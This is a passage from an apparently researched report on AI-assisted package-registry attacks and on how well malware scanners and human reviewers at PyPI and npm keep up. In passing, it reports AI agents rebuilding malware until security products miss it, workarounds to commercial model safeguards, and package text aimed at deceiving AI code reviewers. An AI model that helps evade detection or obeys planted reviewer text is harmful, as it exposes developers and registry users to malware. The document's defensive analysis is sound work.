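There is more evidence from outside package registries. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that uses AI to change its behavior while running, which an ordinary script can't do. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, described more modest gains in productivity, including in writing malware and deceiving people. By May, Google had found several more malware families that used AI to disguise themselves, but it called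 such efforts "often experimental".

The program with the made-up severity score is Google's most striking case. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool and let an attacker get past two-factor login, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. Google has high confidence that criminals used AI to find the flaw and write the program. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the tool's developer and may have prevented the attack.

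Other examples from Google are clumsier. Malware aimed at Ukrainian organizations contained large amounts of AI-written filler to make it look harmless. One program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and another had comments pointing out which parts of its code did nothing. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers, like other users, most often ask models for help with research and troubleshooting. It also describes attackers in early 2026 as relying on "traditional supply chain tactics". Its examples include the LiteLLM takeover, in which attackers apparently made little use of AI.

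Anthropic has published the strongest evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, a later and usually harder stage of an attack. The researchers gave each account a risk score based on the attacker, the help Claude provided and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

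Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that unskilled people can now do dangerous things. But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

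Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one of its cases, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. In another, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Earlier malware could also vary its own code, but these agents could change the malware in response to the specific detection that had caught it.

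The cases support a narrower claim than the slogan. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones and they are not typical. Several of the attackers were not beginners, including the Russian group and a Chinese team with a member who was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets. Anthropic's more careful conclusion is that AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, which makes more victims worth attacking, as Murphy and Stone predicted.

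Laboratory work shows that models can write malware that does what it should. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compares AI-written programs with real malware in PowerShell, a scripting language used mainly on Windows. The measure of similarity was

events that both programs cause / events that either program causes.

In the study, the median overlap between the events caused by the AI-written code and those caused by the original malware was 84.5%. Two programs that cause 13 different events between them and share 11 have about that much overlap. In 48.4% of cases, the overlap was complete. The AI-written code often looked quite different from the original even when it behaved the same way, which favors scanners that examine behavior. However, the models were imitating existing malware for researchers, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could use such a program successfully,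 or that criminals prefer it to the ready-made malware they can already get.

Criminals' conversations suggest that beginners have gained little from AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. Most people who found AI useful for programming could already program, and they used it for general tasks, often in legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability or make malware meaningfully better. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with AI, another replied that the result would be easy work for a security analyst.

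The researchers later extended the collection to July 2026. By then, many forum members were using Claude for programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it. The safeguards on commercial models seemed to be working, since methods for getting around them had become more elaborate.

Hughes and colleagues did not study government-backed groups, and they admit that successful criminals may keep quiet about their methods. But they argue that forum members gain status by showing off and earn money by selling tools, so a real breakthrough should have left some evidence. This argument is persuasive for ordinary forum members but less so for small, private groups. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend, and this warning applies to much of the evidence on packages.

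### More competent attackers or more clumsy attempts?

So far, the evidence on packages suggests that AI is helping unskilled attackers make far more bad attempts rather than making them competent. The person behind prt-scan used AI to reach hundreds of projects but still didn't understand the system they were attacking. PromptMink fits neither pattern well, because the attackers behind it were already experienced and AI seems mainly to have made them faster. Hughes and colleagues found the same benefit for skilled programmers. The evidence that AI makes unskilled attackers competent comes largely from break-ins that Anthropic selected for publication and from hackerbot-claw, whose operator may have been an expert.

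If AI mostly multiplies clumsy attempts, a rule requiring maintainer approval for a newcomer's tests will stop 5,000 attempts almost as well as 500, although maintainers will have more requests to review. If AI instead creates competent attackers, more of them will get into well-run projects, where one successful attack can affect more people than dozens against hobby projects.

GitHub could do the most to settle the question, because it can see failed attempts as well as successful ones. It could publish monthly counts of malicious pull requests and their success rates, separately for well-protected and poorly protected projects. If attackers are becoming more competent, their success rate against well-protected projects should rise, whereas a greater number of clumsy attempts should add pull requests without raising that rate. GitHub would have to allow for changes to its own workflow defaults,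 which should lower success rates whatever the attackers do.

Wiz may already have the data for a smaller test, because the same attacker ran prt-scan first with crude scripts and then with AI. Wiz reports one success rate for the whole campaign, but separate rates for March and April would show whether AI made each attempt more likely to succeed or only increased the number of attempts, if the targets were about equally hard to attack.

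To measure the effect of skill directly, researchers could ask beginners and experts to attack a specially built test project, with half of each group using AI. If AI closed most of the gap between the groups, that would support Anthropic's claim about sophisticated attacks. If it helped the experts more, that would support the forum study.

Registries could check a random sample of malicious packages, and harmless packages published in the same week, for signs of AI authorship. The comparison is necessary because many honest developers also use AI. If 40% of both groups showed such signs, attackers would be using AI about as often as other developers. Researchers could then see whether the AI-written malicious packages stayed available longer or infected more people than other malicious packages.

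## How well automated scanners tell malicious packages from ordinary ones

Whether a person or a model wrote a malicious package, a scanner has to find it among a far larger number of harmless ones. Three measures describe how well it does this. Recall is the share of malicious packages it flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious. Developers of recent scanners report good results on all three. But precision depends on the share of scanned packages that are malicious, which is typically hundreds of times higher in a test set than among the packages a registry receives.

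### How scanners decide

The simplest scanners apply fixed rules. They unpack the archive, search its files for a list of patterns, and flag the package if any pattern matches. Some patterns are exact fingerprints of known malware. Others describe suspicious operations, such as running a system command during installation. These can catch new malware, but harmless packages perform the same operations. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a harmless package that encodes an image with a malicious one that encodes system information. Both make a network request, and three well-known rule-based scanners wrongly flagged the harmless one. Since a single match is enough to flag a package, adding a rule can never reduce the number of false alarms.

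Another kind of scanner installs and runs the package in an isolated, disposable environment. It records which files the package opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts, then checks that record against rules. Running the package may reveal what hard-to-read code does. However, the scanner records only what happens during the test, and some malware, like the typo-crypto package, runs only when it receives a particular input. Behavior can also be as ambiguous as code. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, tested Packj, a scanner that monitors running packages, on npm. It caught 96% of the malware, but its precision of 60% implies that it also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless packages.

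A trained classifier turns each package into a list of numbers, such as how often the code opens files or connects to a server. A learning algorithm finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate known malware from known harmless packages. The classifier then scores each new package and flags those that score above a threshold its operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

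MalGuard, a classifier that Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, built for PyPI, first maps which functions in a package call which others, then measures how central each one is. One of its measures is

degree centrality = direct connections / (number of functions − 1).

In a map of 11 functions, one that connects to 5 of the other 10 has a centrality of 0.5. MalGuard uses this measure on the reasoning that malware tends to rely mainly on a few sensitive operations, which a large legitimate package may use only incidentally. Its developers ranked functions by their average centrality in known malware, then had a language model discard those that attackers have no special use for, such as the one that prints text. MalGuard doesn't need the language model again when it scans a package.

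Language models can also analyze the code directly. SocketAI uses models to examine a package file by file and flags the whole package if they classify any file as malicious, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of files. If a model wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless package with 50 files has about a 5% chance of being flagged. PyGuard, developed by Guo, Liu and colleagues, compares the package's sequence of operations with 304 patterns drawn from malicious and harmless code. If no pattern is decisive, a language model classifies the package using the most similar past cases.

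Agents can investigate a package as well as read its code. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) describes a system in which a supervising model makes a plan and gives tasks to two smaller models. One decodes hidden text and can run suspicious fragments in isolation, while the other looks up web addresses and fetches files from them. The supervisor revises the plan after each answer. If the decoded text contains a web address, for example, the supervisor may have that address checked before it writes its report.

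These methods differ greatly in speed. The figures below come from three studies that used different computers, so small differences mean little.

| Scanner | Method | Time per package | Model fees per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifiers | Trained on examples | Under 1 second | None |
| Bandit4Mal | Fixed rules | 1.5 seconds | None |
| OSSGadget | Fixed rules | 4.1 seconds | None |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules | 25 seconds | None |
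| PyGuard | Patterns, then a language model | 34 seconds | $0.023 |
| SocketAI | Language models read every file | 165 seconds | $0.156 |
| CHASE | Agents | 273 seconds (median) | None; runs on its own hardware |

CHASE can analyze ten packages at once on one graphics processor, which brings its effective time per package below 30 seconds. Reliable timings for running packages in isolation are harder to find. The PyGuard study reports 579 seconds for Hercule, but in one place it calls Hercule a dynamic tool and in another it describes Hercule as analyzing code without running it.

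### Why one false alarm in a hundred is too many

The Python Software Foundation oversaw a pilot of automatic malware scanning on PyPI in 2020, and administrators switched it off two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), which later appeared as *Bad Snakes* (2023), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community who had worked on the checks and an academic who studied such scanners. PyPI's administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high. The scanners in the study had false-positive rates between 15% and 97%, and stricter settings made them miss too much malware to be useful. Some rules flagged harmless packages more often than malicious ones. PyPI's own checks caught 59% of malicious packages and flagged a third of popular ones, according to Dark Reading's *One-Third of Popular PyPI Packages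 Mistakenly Flagged as Malicious*.

A limit of 0.01% sounds excessive until one counts the harmless files. PyPI receives about 10,700 files a day. Assume that 10 of them are malicious and that a scanner has 95% recall, so that it catches 9.5 on an average day. Then

precision = malicious files caught / (malicious files caught + harmless files flagged).

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
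|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

A scanner that correctly clears 99% of harmless files would therefore still have 92% of its flags turn out to be false alarms. Even if it caught all 10 malicious files, its precision at the same 1% false-positive rate would rise only from 8% to 9%.

The 95% recall and the 10 malicious files a day are both assumptions, but two live tests suggest that 10 is about right. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day among 91,949 PyPI packages scanned over 37 days, or about one in 1,000. The MalGuard team found one in 570. Both scanners probably missed some, so the true share may be higher. Even with 20 malicious files a day, precision at a 1% false-positive rate would be only 15%.

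A company can tolerate a much higher false-positive rate than a registry can. *One Detector Fits All* also monitored the 1,596 packages that a multinational software company used, with the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate. This produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, presumably because few of those packages released a new version on any given day. The same setting would produce more than 1,000 a day on PyPI.

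### What recent scanners achieve

The MalGuard team trained its classifier on four-fifths of a collection of 9,664 malicious and 10,000 popular harmless packages, then tested it on the rest. It detected 98.4% of the malicious packages (its recall), and 99.6% of the packages it flagged were malicious (its precision). Because about half of the packages were malicious, that precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of nearly 0.4%. At that rate, the scanner would raise about 41 false alarms a day in the PyPI example, and its precision would fall to 19%.

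Toda and Mori tested CHASE under more realistic conditions, using 500 malicious packages from a public archive and 2,500 harmless ones chosen at random from new PyPI packages published between July and September 2025. On the first attempt, CHASE caught 492 of the malicious packages (98.4%) and ran out of time on the other eight. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 2,475 harmless packages it finished (0.08%), both because of code that was insecure but not malicious. On the same 3,000 packages, GuardDog caught 85% of the malware and wrongly flagged 206 harmless packages, while MalGuard caught 92% with a precision of 97%.

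CHASE's precision was 99.6% in this test, but at the same error rates it would be about 53% on PyPI, with nine false alarms a day. Precision falls only because malicious code is rarer in the PyPI example, at about one file in 1,070, than in the test, where one package in six was malicious. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test produced only two false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01% to 0.29%, which would mean between 1 and 31 false alarms a day.

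Not every language model does so well. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil et al., 2026) tested 13 models on the same files, using five prompting methods and up to three settings for how random the answers were. Recall was below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompting method and setting, but precision was below 50% in 51% of them. GPT-4.1 had an average F1 of 0.99, a score that is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high, while the smallest Gemma model averaged 0.40. With the same prompting method, one model scored 0 at one randomness setting and 1 at another.

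These results are uncertain because the detection test used only 10 malicious files and 93 harmless ones. Even a model that flagged none of the harmless files could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more than 300 false alarms a day on PyPI. Most of the models were small, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the low averages are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would perform.

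In a larger test on 385 malicious files, Ryan and colleagues asked the models to identify which of 47 signs of malicious intent each file contained. The models missed 59% of the signs. They also reported signs that were absent, often because they mistook an ordinary download or installation command for an attack, as fixed rules also do. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose packages for human review, but not trusting their explanations. A reviewer who has to check both the verdict and the reasons for it saves less time than one would expect from the detection scores.

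### What happens on a live registry

Three teams also tried their scanners on packages as they appeared on PyPI, without knowing in advance which were malicious.

| Scanner | Packages scanned | Confirmed malicious | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 | about 92 | about 74 | 55% |
| MalGuard | 64,348 | 113 | 31 | 78% |
| PyGuard | 8,249 | 219 | up to 14 | at least 94% |

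PyGuard had the highest precision, probably in part because one in 38 of the packages it scanned was malicious, a far higher share than the other teams found. It may also have been the most likely to flag a harmless package. If all 14 of its remaining flags were false alarms, its false-positive rate was 0.17%, compared with 0.08% for *One Detector Fits All* and 0.05% for MalGuard.

MalGuard's false-positive rate was about eight times lower on live packages than in its own test. One likely reason is that the test used popular packages, which tend to be larger and do more things that look suspicious. The PyGuard study cites earlier findings that popular packages cause more false positives. Tests that use them may therefore overestimate the false-positive rate on new uploads, even if they also overestimate how well scanners detect malware.

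These live results are good evidence that scanners can now run without overwhelming administrators with false alarms the way PyPI's old checks did. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the scanners missed.

The line between malicious and harmless is also less clear on a live registry. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstrations that used suspicious functions without doing harm, and 6 were pranks. Some of the 219 packages that PyGuard's developers counted as malicious have names that suggest a student's thesis or a security exercise, though PyPI confirmed and removed them all. Counting such packages as malware raises a scanner's reported precision.

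### Old, copied and familiar malware

Most scanners do best in their own developers' tests. MalGuard's recall with one type of classifier was 98.4% in its developers' study and 92% in Toda and Mori's, but 80% when Guo and colleagues compared it with their own scanner, IntelGuard. The results for PyPI's old rules vary even more. Dark Reading gives their recall as 59%, the PyGuard study as 99%, and *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as 46%. The teams may have configured the rules differently, but the choice of malware also matters.

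Duplicate packages can inflate a classifier's test score, because it can recognise code that was in its training data. Attackers often publish the same code under many names, and when Guo, Liu and colleagues removed the copies from 8,543 malicious packages, only 2,283 different pieces of malicious code remained. Suppose that each piece appears in four packages and that researchers randomly put 80% of the packages in the training set and the rest in the test set. A malicious package in the test set then has a 99% chance of having at least one copy in the training set. MalGuard's developers split their packages this way, and most of their malware came from an earlier collection by Guo's group. Removing the packages a scanner has learned from, as the IntelGuard team did, solves only part of the problem if copies remain under other names.

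Scanners also perform worse on malware newer than their training data. In a separate experiment, the MalGuard study (Gao et al.) trained four simple classifiers on malware from 2021 and 2022. Recall was 80 to 82% on malware from those years but only 51 to 57% on malware from 2024. The recall of EA4MP, a more elaborate scanner built on a small language model, fell from 91% to 71%. False alarms also increased. One classifier's precision dropped from 97% to 73%, which means that, in a test that was half malware, it wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless packages.

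The training set had only 1,281 malicious packages, so a scanner trained on more might stay accurate for longer. MalGuard's developers say they can update it every day because training takes minutes. But daily training cannot teach the scanner to recognise a new kind of malicious package until someone has found the first examples.

Language models have a similar problem, because they may have read about the test malware during training. In the PyGuard study, GPT-4.1 working alone caught 98% of the malware in the main test, but only 79% of a set that the researchers describe as newer than the model's training data. Memorization explains at most part of that drop, because GuardDog, which uses fixed rules and cannot memorize anything, also fell, from 94% to 68%. The newer malware must have been harder to catch for other reasons too. PyGuard's recall fell only from 99% to 94%, which suggests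 that general patterns of behavior go out of date more slowly than rules do.

An agent that can search the web has another advantage on old malware. In one CHASE investigation that Toda and Mori traced, seven security vendors had already flagged a web address in the package. A package published an hour ago will often have no such record, unless its author reused an address from an earlier attack. CHASE's 98.4% may therefore overstate how much malware it would catch on the day of publication, when detection prevents the most installs.

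The test malware is also unusually small. The malicious packages in Ryan and colleagues' collection had a median of 36 lines, and none of the harmless packages they selected had more than 260. Gao and colleagues (not the MalGuard team) compared results by size for 3,049 malicious packages, after removing duplicates. The open model Qwen3-14b caught 92% of malicious packages with less than 5 kilobytes of Python code, but only 58% of larger ones and 35% of those over 700 kilobytes. The researchers had to cut the longest packages to fit the model's input limit, which removed some of the malicious code. Models that accept longer inputs should do better, but they still have to find a few harmful lines in a large program.

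Package size matters most for account takeovers, in which attackers usually add a little code to a large, legitimate package. A scanner that does well on short packages with misleading names may do much worse on a poisoned release of LiteLLM. CHASE is also limited because it reads only the files that run when someone installs or loads a package, and the files those import. Toda and Mori cite a finding that 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack during installation or loading. If CHASE missed all the others, its overall recall would be about 86%.

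Attackers also adapt to scanners, and some may include text in their packages aimed at AI reviewers. Testing a scanner on old malware therefore cannot show how well it would detect packages designed to evade it.

### Combining independent checks

Defenders reply that a registry can combine scanners that aren't accurate enough individually. Suppose it runs two, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and acts only when both flag a file. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of harmless files. In the PyPI example, false alarms would fall from 107 a day to about one and precision would rise from 8% to 89%, while malicious files caught would fall only from 9.5 a day to 9.

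The registry could instead act when either scanner flags a file. The two would then miss only one malicious file in 400, but they would raise 213 false alarms a day. A registry can choose between the two rules based on what happens after a flag. For example, it might require both scanners to agree before it blocks a package automatically, but need only one flag to select a package for closer review.

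There is some evidence that a second check reduces false alarms. Guo and colleagues sent the code that OSSGadget had flagged to a language model, along with similar past cases from PyGuard's collection. False alarms in their main test fell from 2,000 to 192, while recall barely changed, from 88.4% to 87.6%. Toda and Mori propose a similar arrangement for CHASE, in which fast scanners would clear most packages and the slower agents would examine the rest. But the second check cannot catch malware that the first one clears, so with OSSGadget as the first step, even a perfect second step would miss about 12% of the malware.

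The larger difficulty is that a malicious package that escapes one scanner is more likely to escape another. The PyGuard study ran four rule-based scanners on 8,543 malicious packages, and only 64 escaped all four. The combined scanners therefore missed few packages, but still more than 20 times as many as the one to three expected from their individual miss rates if their misses had been unrelated.

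False alarms overlap in the same way, since an unusual but harmless package looks odd to every scanner. If one scanner also flags half of the harmless files that the other flags, requiring both to agree leaves 53 false alarms a day instead of one, and precision is only 14%.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they examine different things. PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in its main test, all with harmful code outside the Python code that it reads. Another scanner that reads the same files would probably miss them too, but one that installs the package and monitors what happens might catch them. A package's publisher and history also provide evidence that doesn't depend on its code, although that evidence is misleading after an attacker takes over the package.

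LastPyMile, which the MalGuard study describes, compares a PyPI package's published archive with its public source code. It looks for code that the public source doesn't contain, so it doesn't have to judge whether the code seems malicious. A similar comparison might have drawn attention to the XZ Utils backdoor. However, legitimate build systems also add files to an archive, so differences are not always suspicious. An attacker with a maintainer's access can also put the malicious code in the public source.

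## Whether review can keep up with the number of packages

Even the best scanner leaves doubtful cases for people to settle, and reviewers keep up only if they close cases as fast as new ones arrive. PyPI publishes enough figures for a rough forecast. Its reviewers can probably handle an ordinary day even if reports double. But sudden surges have overwhelmed them before, and they would quickly fall behind if every malicious package needed its own investigation.

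### How fast the registries are growing

In 2025, developers published more than 3.9 million new files on PyPI and created more than 130,000 projects, or about 356 projects a day. In April 2026, PyPI reported 700 to 800 new projects a day, and a month later *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) reported more than 900. *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person* (Hopper, 2026) gives a lower figure of 8,000 to 24,000 new projects a month, or at most 800 a day. The 2025 average calculated from Sonatype's data is also higher, at about 590 a day, which would make the increase smaller.

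Attackers can also poison a new version of an existing project, so review must also keep up with the number of releases, which has grown more slowly. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), an article by the developer of a malware scanner, finds that weekly releases have risen 30% since 2025. Its author attributes the increase to AI and says many of the new packages use risky functions unnecessarily, which makes harmless code look malicious. If this is common, false alarms will grow faster than uploads.

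npm is much larger. Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, counted about 40,000 new npm packages a month in the second half of 2025 and about 100,000 a month by May 2026, or more than 3,000 a day. Over the same period, the share with an em dash in their documentation rose from about 5% to 30%, which Staltz takes as a sign of AI authorship. That is a crude test, and Staltz works for Socket, which sells automated scanning, but the count of packages doesn't depend on it.

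GitHub, which runs npm, publishes nothing comparable to PyPI's figures on reports and response times. The nearest figures are for malware advisories, public notices that identify malicious packages. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* gives these totals:

| Year | npm malware advisories |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,433 |
| 2023 | 1,703 |
| 2024 | 4,268 |
| 2025 | 7,197 |

The 2022 total includes older malware that GitHub added when it began publishing these advisories. By GitHub's count, two waves of the Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 1,200 packages in 2025. If each package received an advisory, the worm would account for about a sixth of that year's advisories.

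An advisory records a finished case, so the totals don't show how many reports GitHub received, how long they waited or how many people reviewed them. GitHub also doesn't say how many packages npm's new publish-time scan holds for human review, which would be the best measure of its reviewers' workload. That workload is probably much heavier than PyPI's. Aguirre's *Open Source Supply Chain Threats* reports 1,092 malicious packages on npm and 136 on PyPI in December 2025 alone.

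### The weekend PyPI closed to newcomers

On Saturday 20 May 2023, PyPI stopped accepting new users and new projects. Its notice said that malicious activity had "outpaced our ability to respond to it in a timely fashion", as quoted in TechRadar's *PyPl suspends new projects and user sign-ups following flood of malware*. Reports had climbed to about 40 a day, and two of the three people who usually handled them were on leave, according to The Stack's *235.7 billion downloads, 2 staff on call*. Ee Durbin, director of infrastructure at the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit that runs PyPI, described being "burnt out after two weeks of doing it".

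The suspension lasted about 29 hours, according to Computing's *PyPI repository restored after temporarily suspending new activity*. Some coverage treated it as a sign of collapse, while ReversingLabs quotes Durbin calling it "just a matter of human capacity". Both descriptions are fair, because the attack was not especially large, but PyPI had so few reviewers that it had to close to newcomers when two were absent.

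PyPI suspended sign-ups again for nearly six days from 27 December 2023. The notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Python Package Index incident* (2023), again mentioned administrators on leave. A third suspension, on 28 March 2024, lasted about ten and a half hours and also blocked new projects. Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024) attributes it to an ongoing malware campaign.

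Closing registration stops floods from new accounts, but it also blocks every honest newcomer and doesn't stop poisoned releases from existing accounts. In June 2024, after a campaign of more than 160 projects, PyPI took the narrower step of refusing new accounts with Outlook and Hotmail addresses. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) gave "our current capacity for response and tooling" as the reason. Two years later, PyPI (2026) let Outlook users register again and began rejecting disposable email addresses instead.

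### How PyPI handles reports now

PyPI has had one full-time safety and security engineer, Mike Fiedler, since August 2023. A few volunteer administrators help, and outside researchers do most of the scanning. Fiedler told Kennedy (2026) in *Security of everything at PyCon 2026* that there was still "not enough capacity, not enough time". Some volunteers also felt free to do less once PyPI had a paid engineer.

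Better tools have helped a great deal. Administrators used to respond to malicious projects mainly by deleting them, and because deletion is almost impossible to reverse, they had to be sure first. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative they have used since August 2024. A quarantined project disappears from the list that installers use, and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it intact. A reviewer can therefore quarantine a project on suspicion, even from a phone at the weekend, and investigate afterwards.

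By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by disguising some code, then corrected it. The low reversal rate suggests administrators were still quarantining only fairly clear cases.

PyPI then proposed to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports. Under one version of the rule, two reports from vetted researchers would be enough, or one from a vetted researcher and one from an ordinary user. By 2026 a similar system was running. Fiedler told Kennedy that PyPI quarantines projects based on reports from some people with strong records of reporting malware, and a person then confirms or reverses the decision. One of these trusted reporters, Kamil Mankowski, is a volunteer who often reports malware within 30 minutes of publication, with no false alarms.

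Automation does not always make the response faster. The attackers who took over LiteLLM also poisoned a package called telnyx. According to PyPI, its system quarantined telnyx without an administrator 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report, whereas LiteLLM's quarantine took 1 hour 12 minutes. An automatic quarantine has to wait for reports that meet its criteria, and fewer people may have been looking at telnyx than at LiteLLM, which is very popular and drew 13 user reports.

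The system also depends on a few people. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of Fiedler's first year, counts 76 people who reported malware through the new reporting system. Three of them submitted more than 200 reports each, which together made up over 600 of the roughly 1,400 that PyPI received that way. If one of the three had stopped reporting, PyPI would have had fewer reports to review, but its users would have been less safe because more malware would have gone unreported.

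In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% within 4 hours and 92% within 24, and the slowest took 4 days. Reports have since become more frequent. Larson counts more than 2,800, or nearly 8 a day, between the 2025 and 2026 PyCon US conferences.

These response times start when somebody reports a package, so they leave out the time before anyone notices it. If the 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM's malicious versions came at an even rate, about 62,000 came before the first report, and faster review could have prevented only the rest.

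### When a backlog grows

A simple model describes the reviewers' position. A backlog grows when

alerts per day × minutes per alert > reviewer minutes per day.

An alert is anything a person has to judge, whether it comes from a user, a researcher or a scanner. Even a small daily shortfall in reviewing alerts causes long delays if it lasts. If 30 alerts arrive each day, each takes 10 minutes and the reviewers have a total of 240 minutes a day, they finish 24 and leave 6. After 100 days, 600 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits 25 days if alerts are reviewed in the order they arrive.

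PyPI once had a nine-month backlog of requests to take over abandoned projects' names. By December 2025, it had cleared the backlog and was giving new requests a first look in less than a week on average. Honest users can tolerate a nine-month wait for a name, but a malware report would be useless after that long.

PyPI's average malware workload is still light. According to PyPI, administrators resolved over 90% of issues within a day in 2023 and 2024, and spent under a minute on more than 95% of those. Up to about 15% of all issues may therefore have taken more than a minute. If each of those took an hour, which is a guess, the average would be about 10 minutes per issue, and one person could handle 8 reports a day in about 80 minutes.

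A third of reports in 2025 still took more than four hours, probably because reviewers need to sleep. A reviewer who worked the same eight hours every day and answered instantly would handle only half of randomly timed reports within four hours: those that arrived during the shift or in the four hours before it. PyPI did better, at 66%, because its administrators also respond at night and at weekends. But it had no round-the-clock team in 2024, and one report that year waited 6,000 minutes, more than four days, over the Fourth of July holiday.

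The May 2023 suspension also fits the model. At 10 minutes each, 40 reports a day would take nearly seven hours, a full day's work for the one remaining administrator, including on weekends. The work may have taken longer, because reports then arrived by email and quarantine did not exist.

### Three forecasts for the next two years

PyPI's current workload is light partly because outside researchers discard their scanners' false alarms before reporting anything. That may change, because Anthropic is helping to pay for tools that would automatically review every upload, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. PyPI would then find more malware itself, but it would also have to deal with the false alarms.

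The forecasts below assume that such a system is running. On the first day it raises 10 false alarms, which is about 0.1% of the files PyPI receives, and catches 10 malicious packages. The 20 alerts take an average of 10 minutes each to review, or 200 minutes in total. The reviewers have 240 minutes a day between them, since Fiedler also has software to build and the others are volunteers. All of these are round numbers chosen for illustration, and all growth is at a constant percentage rate.

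| Scenario | Work per day after two years | Backlog begins after | Backlog after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts double, staff stay the same | 400 minutes | 6 months | 164 days of work |
| Scanners improve as fast as volume grows | 300 minutes | 12 months | 44 days of work |
| Attackers split campaigns into unlike ones | 560 minutes | 5 to 6 months | 300 days of work |

If artifacts double and nothing else changes, alerts also double, to 40 a day. The reviewers' spare 40 minutes a day are gone in six months, and after two years about 3,900 alerts are waiting. This result depends on reviewer time, and an extra 160 minutes a day would prevent the backlog. That is about 19 hours a week, or half a full-time job. The cost would be small for a registry that most Python developers use, though half a job would not cover nights and holidays.

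In the second forecast, the number of artifacts doubles while the scanner's false-positive rate halves, so false alarms stay at 10 a day. A backlog still forms because the scanner also catches twice as many malicious packages, and a person has to confirm each one. The time it takes to confirm that a package is malicious determines whether reviewers can keep up. If automatic quarantine and a clear summary of the evidence cut that time from 10 minutes to 5, total review time stays at 200 minutes and they can. But the summary has to be right, and Ryan and colleagues found that language models often gave wrong reasons for their verdicts.

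In the third forecast, the number of artifacts does not grow at all. Suppose that the 10 malicious packages of the first day belong to 2 campaigns, that a reviewer needs 45 minutes to understand a new campaign, and that each package then takes 1 minute to confirm. The work is

campaigns × 45 minutes + packages × 1 minute,

or 100 minutes, the same as before. If attackers gradually make the packages so different that each one needs its own investigation, those 10 packages take 460 minutes. With the false alarms, the total reaches 560, more than twice what the reviewers have. The number of distinct campaigns decides this result.

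The two assumptions that matter most are the false-positive rate and the time each alert takes to review. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the scanner would raise about 100 false alarms on the first day, and reviewers would need nearly 17 hours to clear those alone. But if every alert took one minute, 40 a day would take only 40 minutes, and doubling would be harmless. PyPI has published a handling time only for reports that people had already screened, so the time needed to review a scanner's raw output is unknown.

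In practice, PyPI would keep thousands of alerts from piling up by closing registration, as it has before, quarantining more packages before reviewing them, or ignoring the least alarming alerts. A shortage of reviewers would therefore cause more mistakes and more inconvenience for honest publishers, though perhaps never a long queue.

### Why campaigns may matter more than packages

In the third forecast, the reviewers start with 40 spare minutes a day. In that time they could confirm 40 more packages from campaigns they already understand, raising the number of malicious packages confirmed that day from 10 to 50, but they couldn't fit in another campaign.

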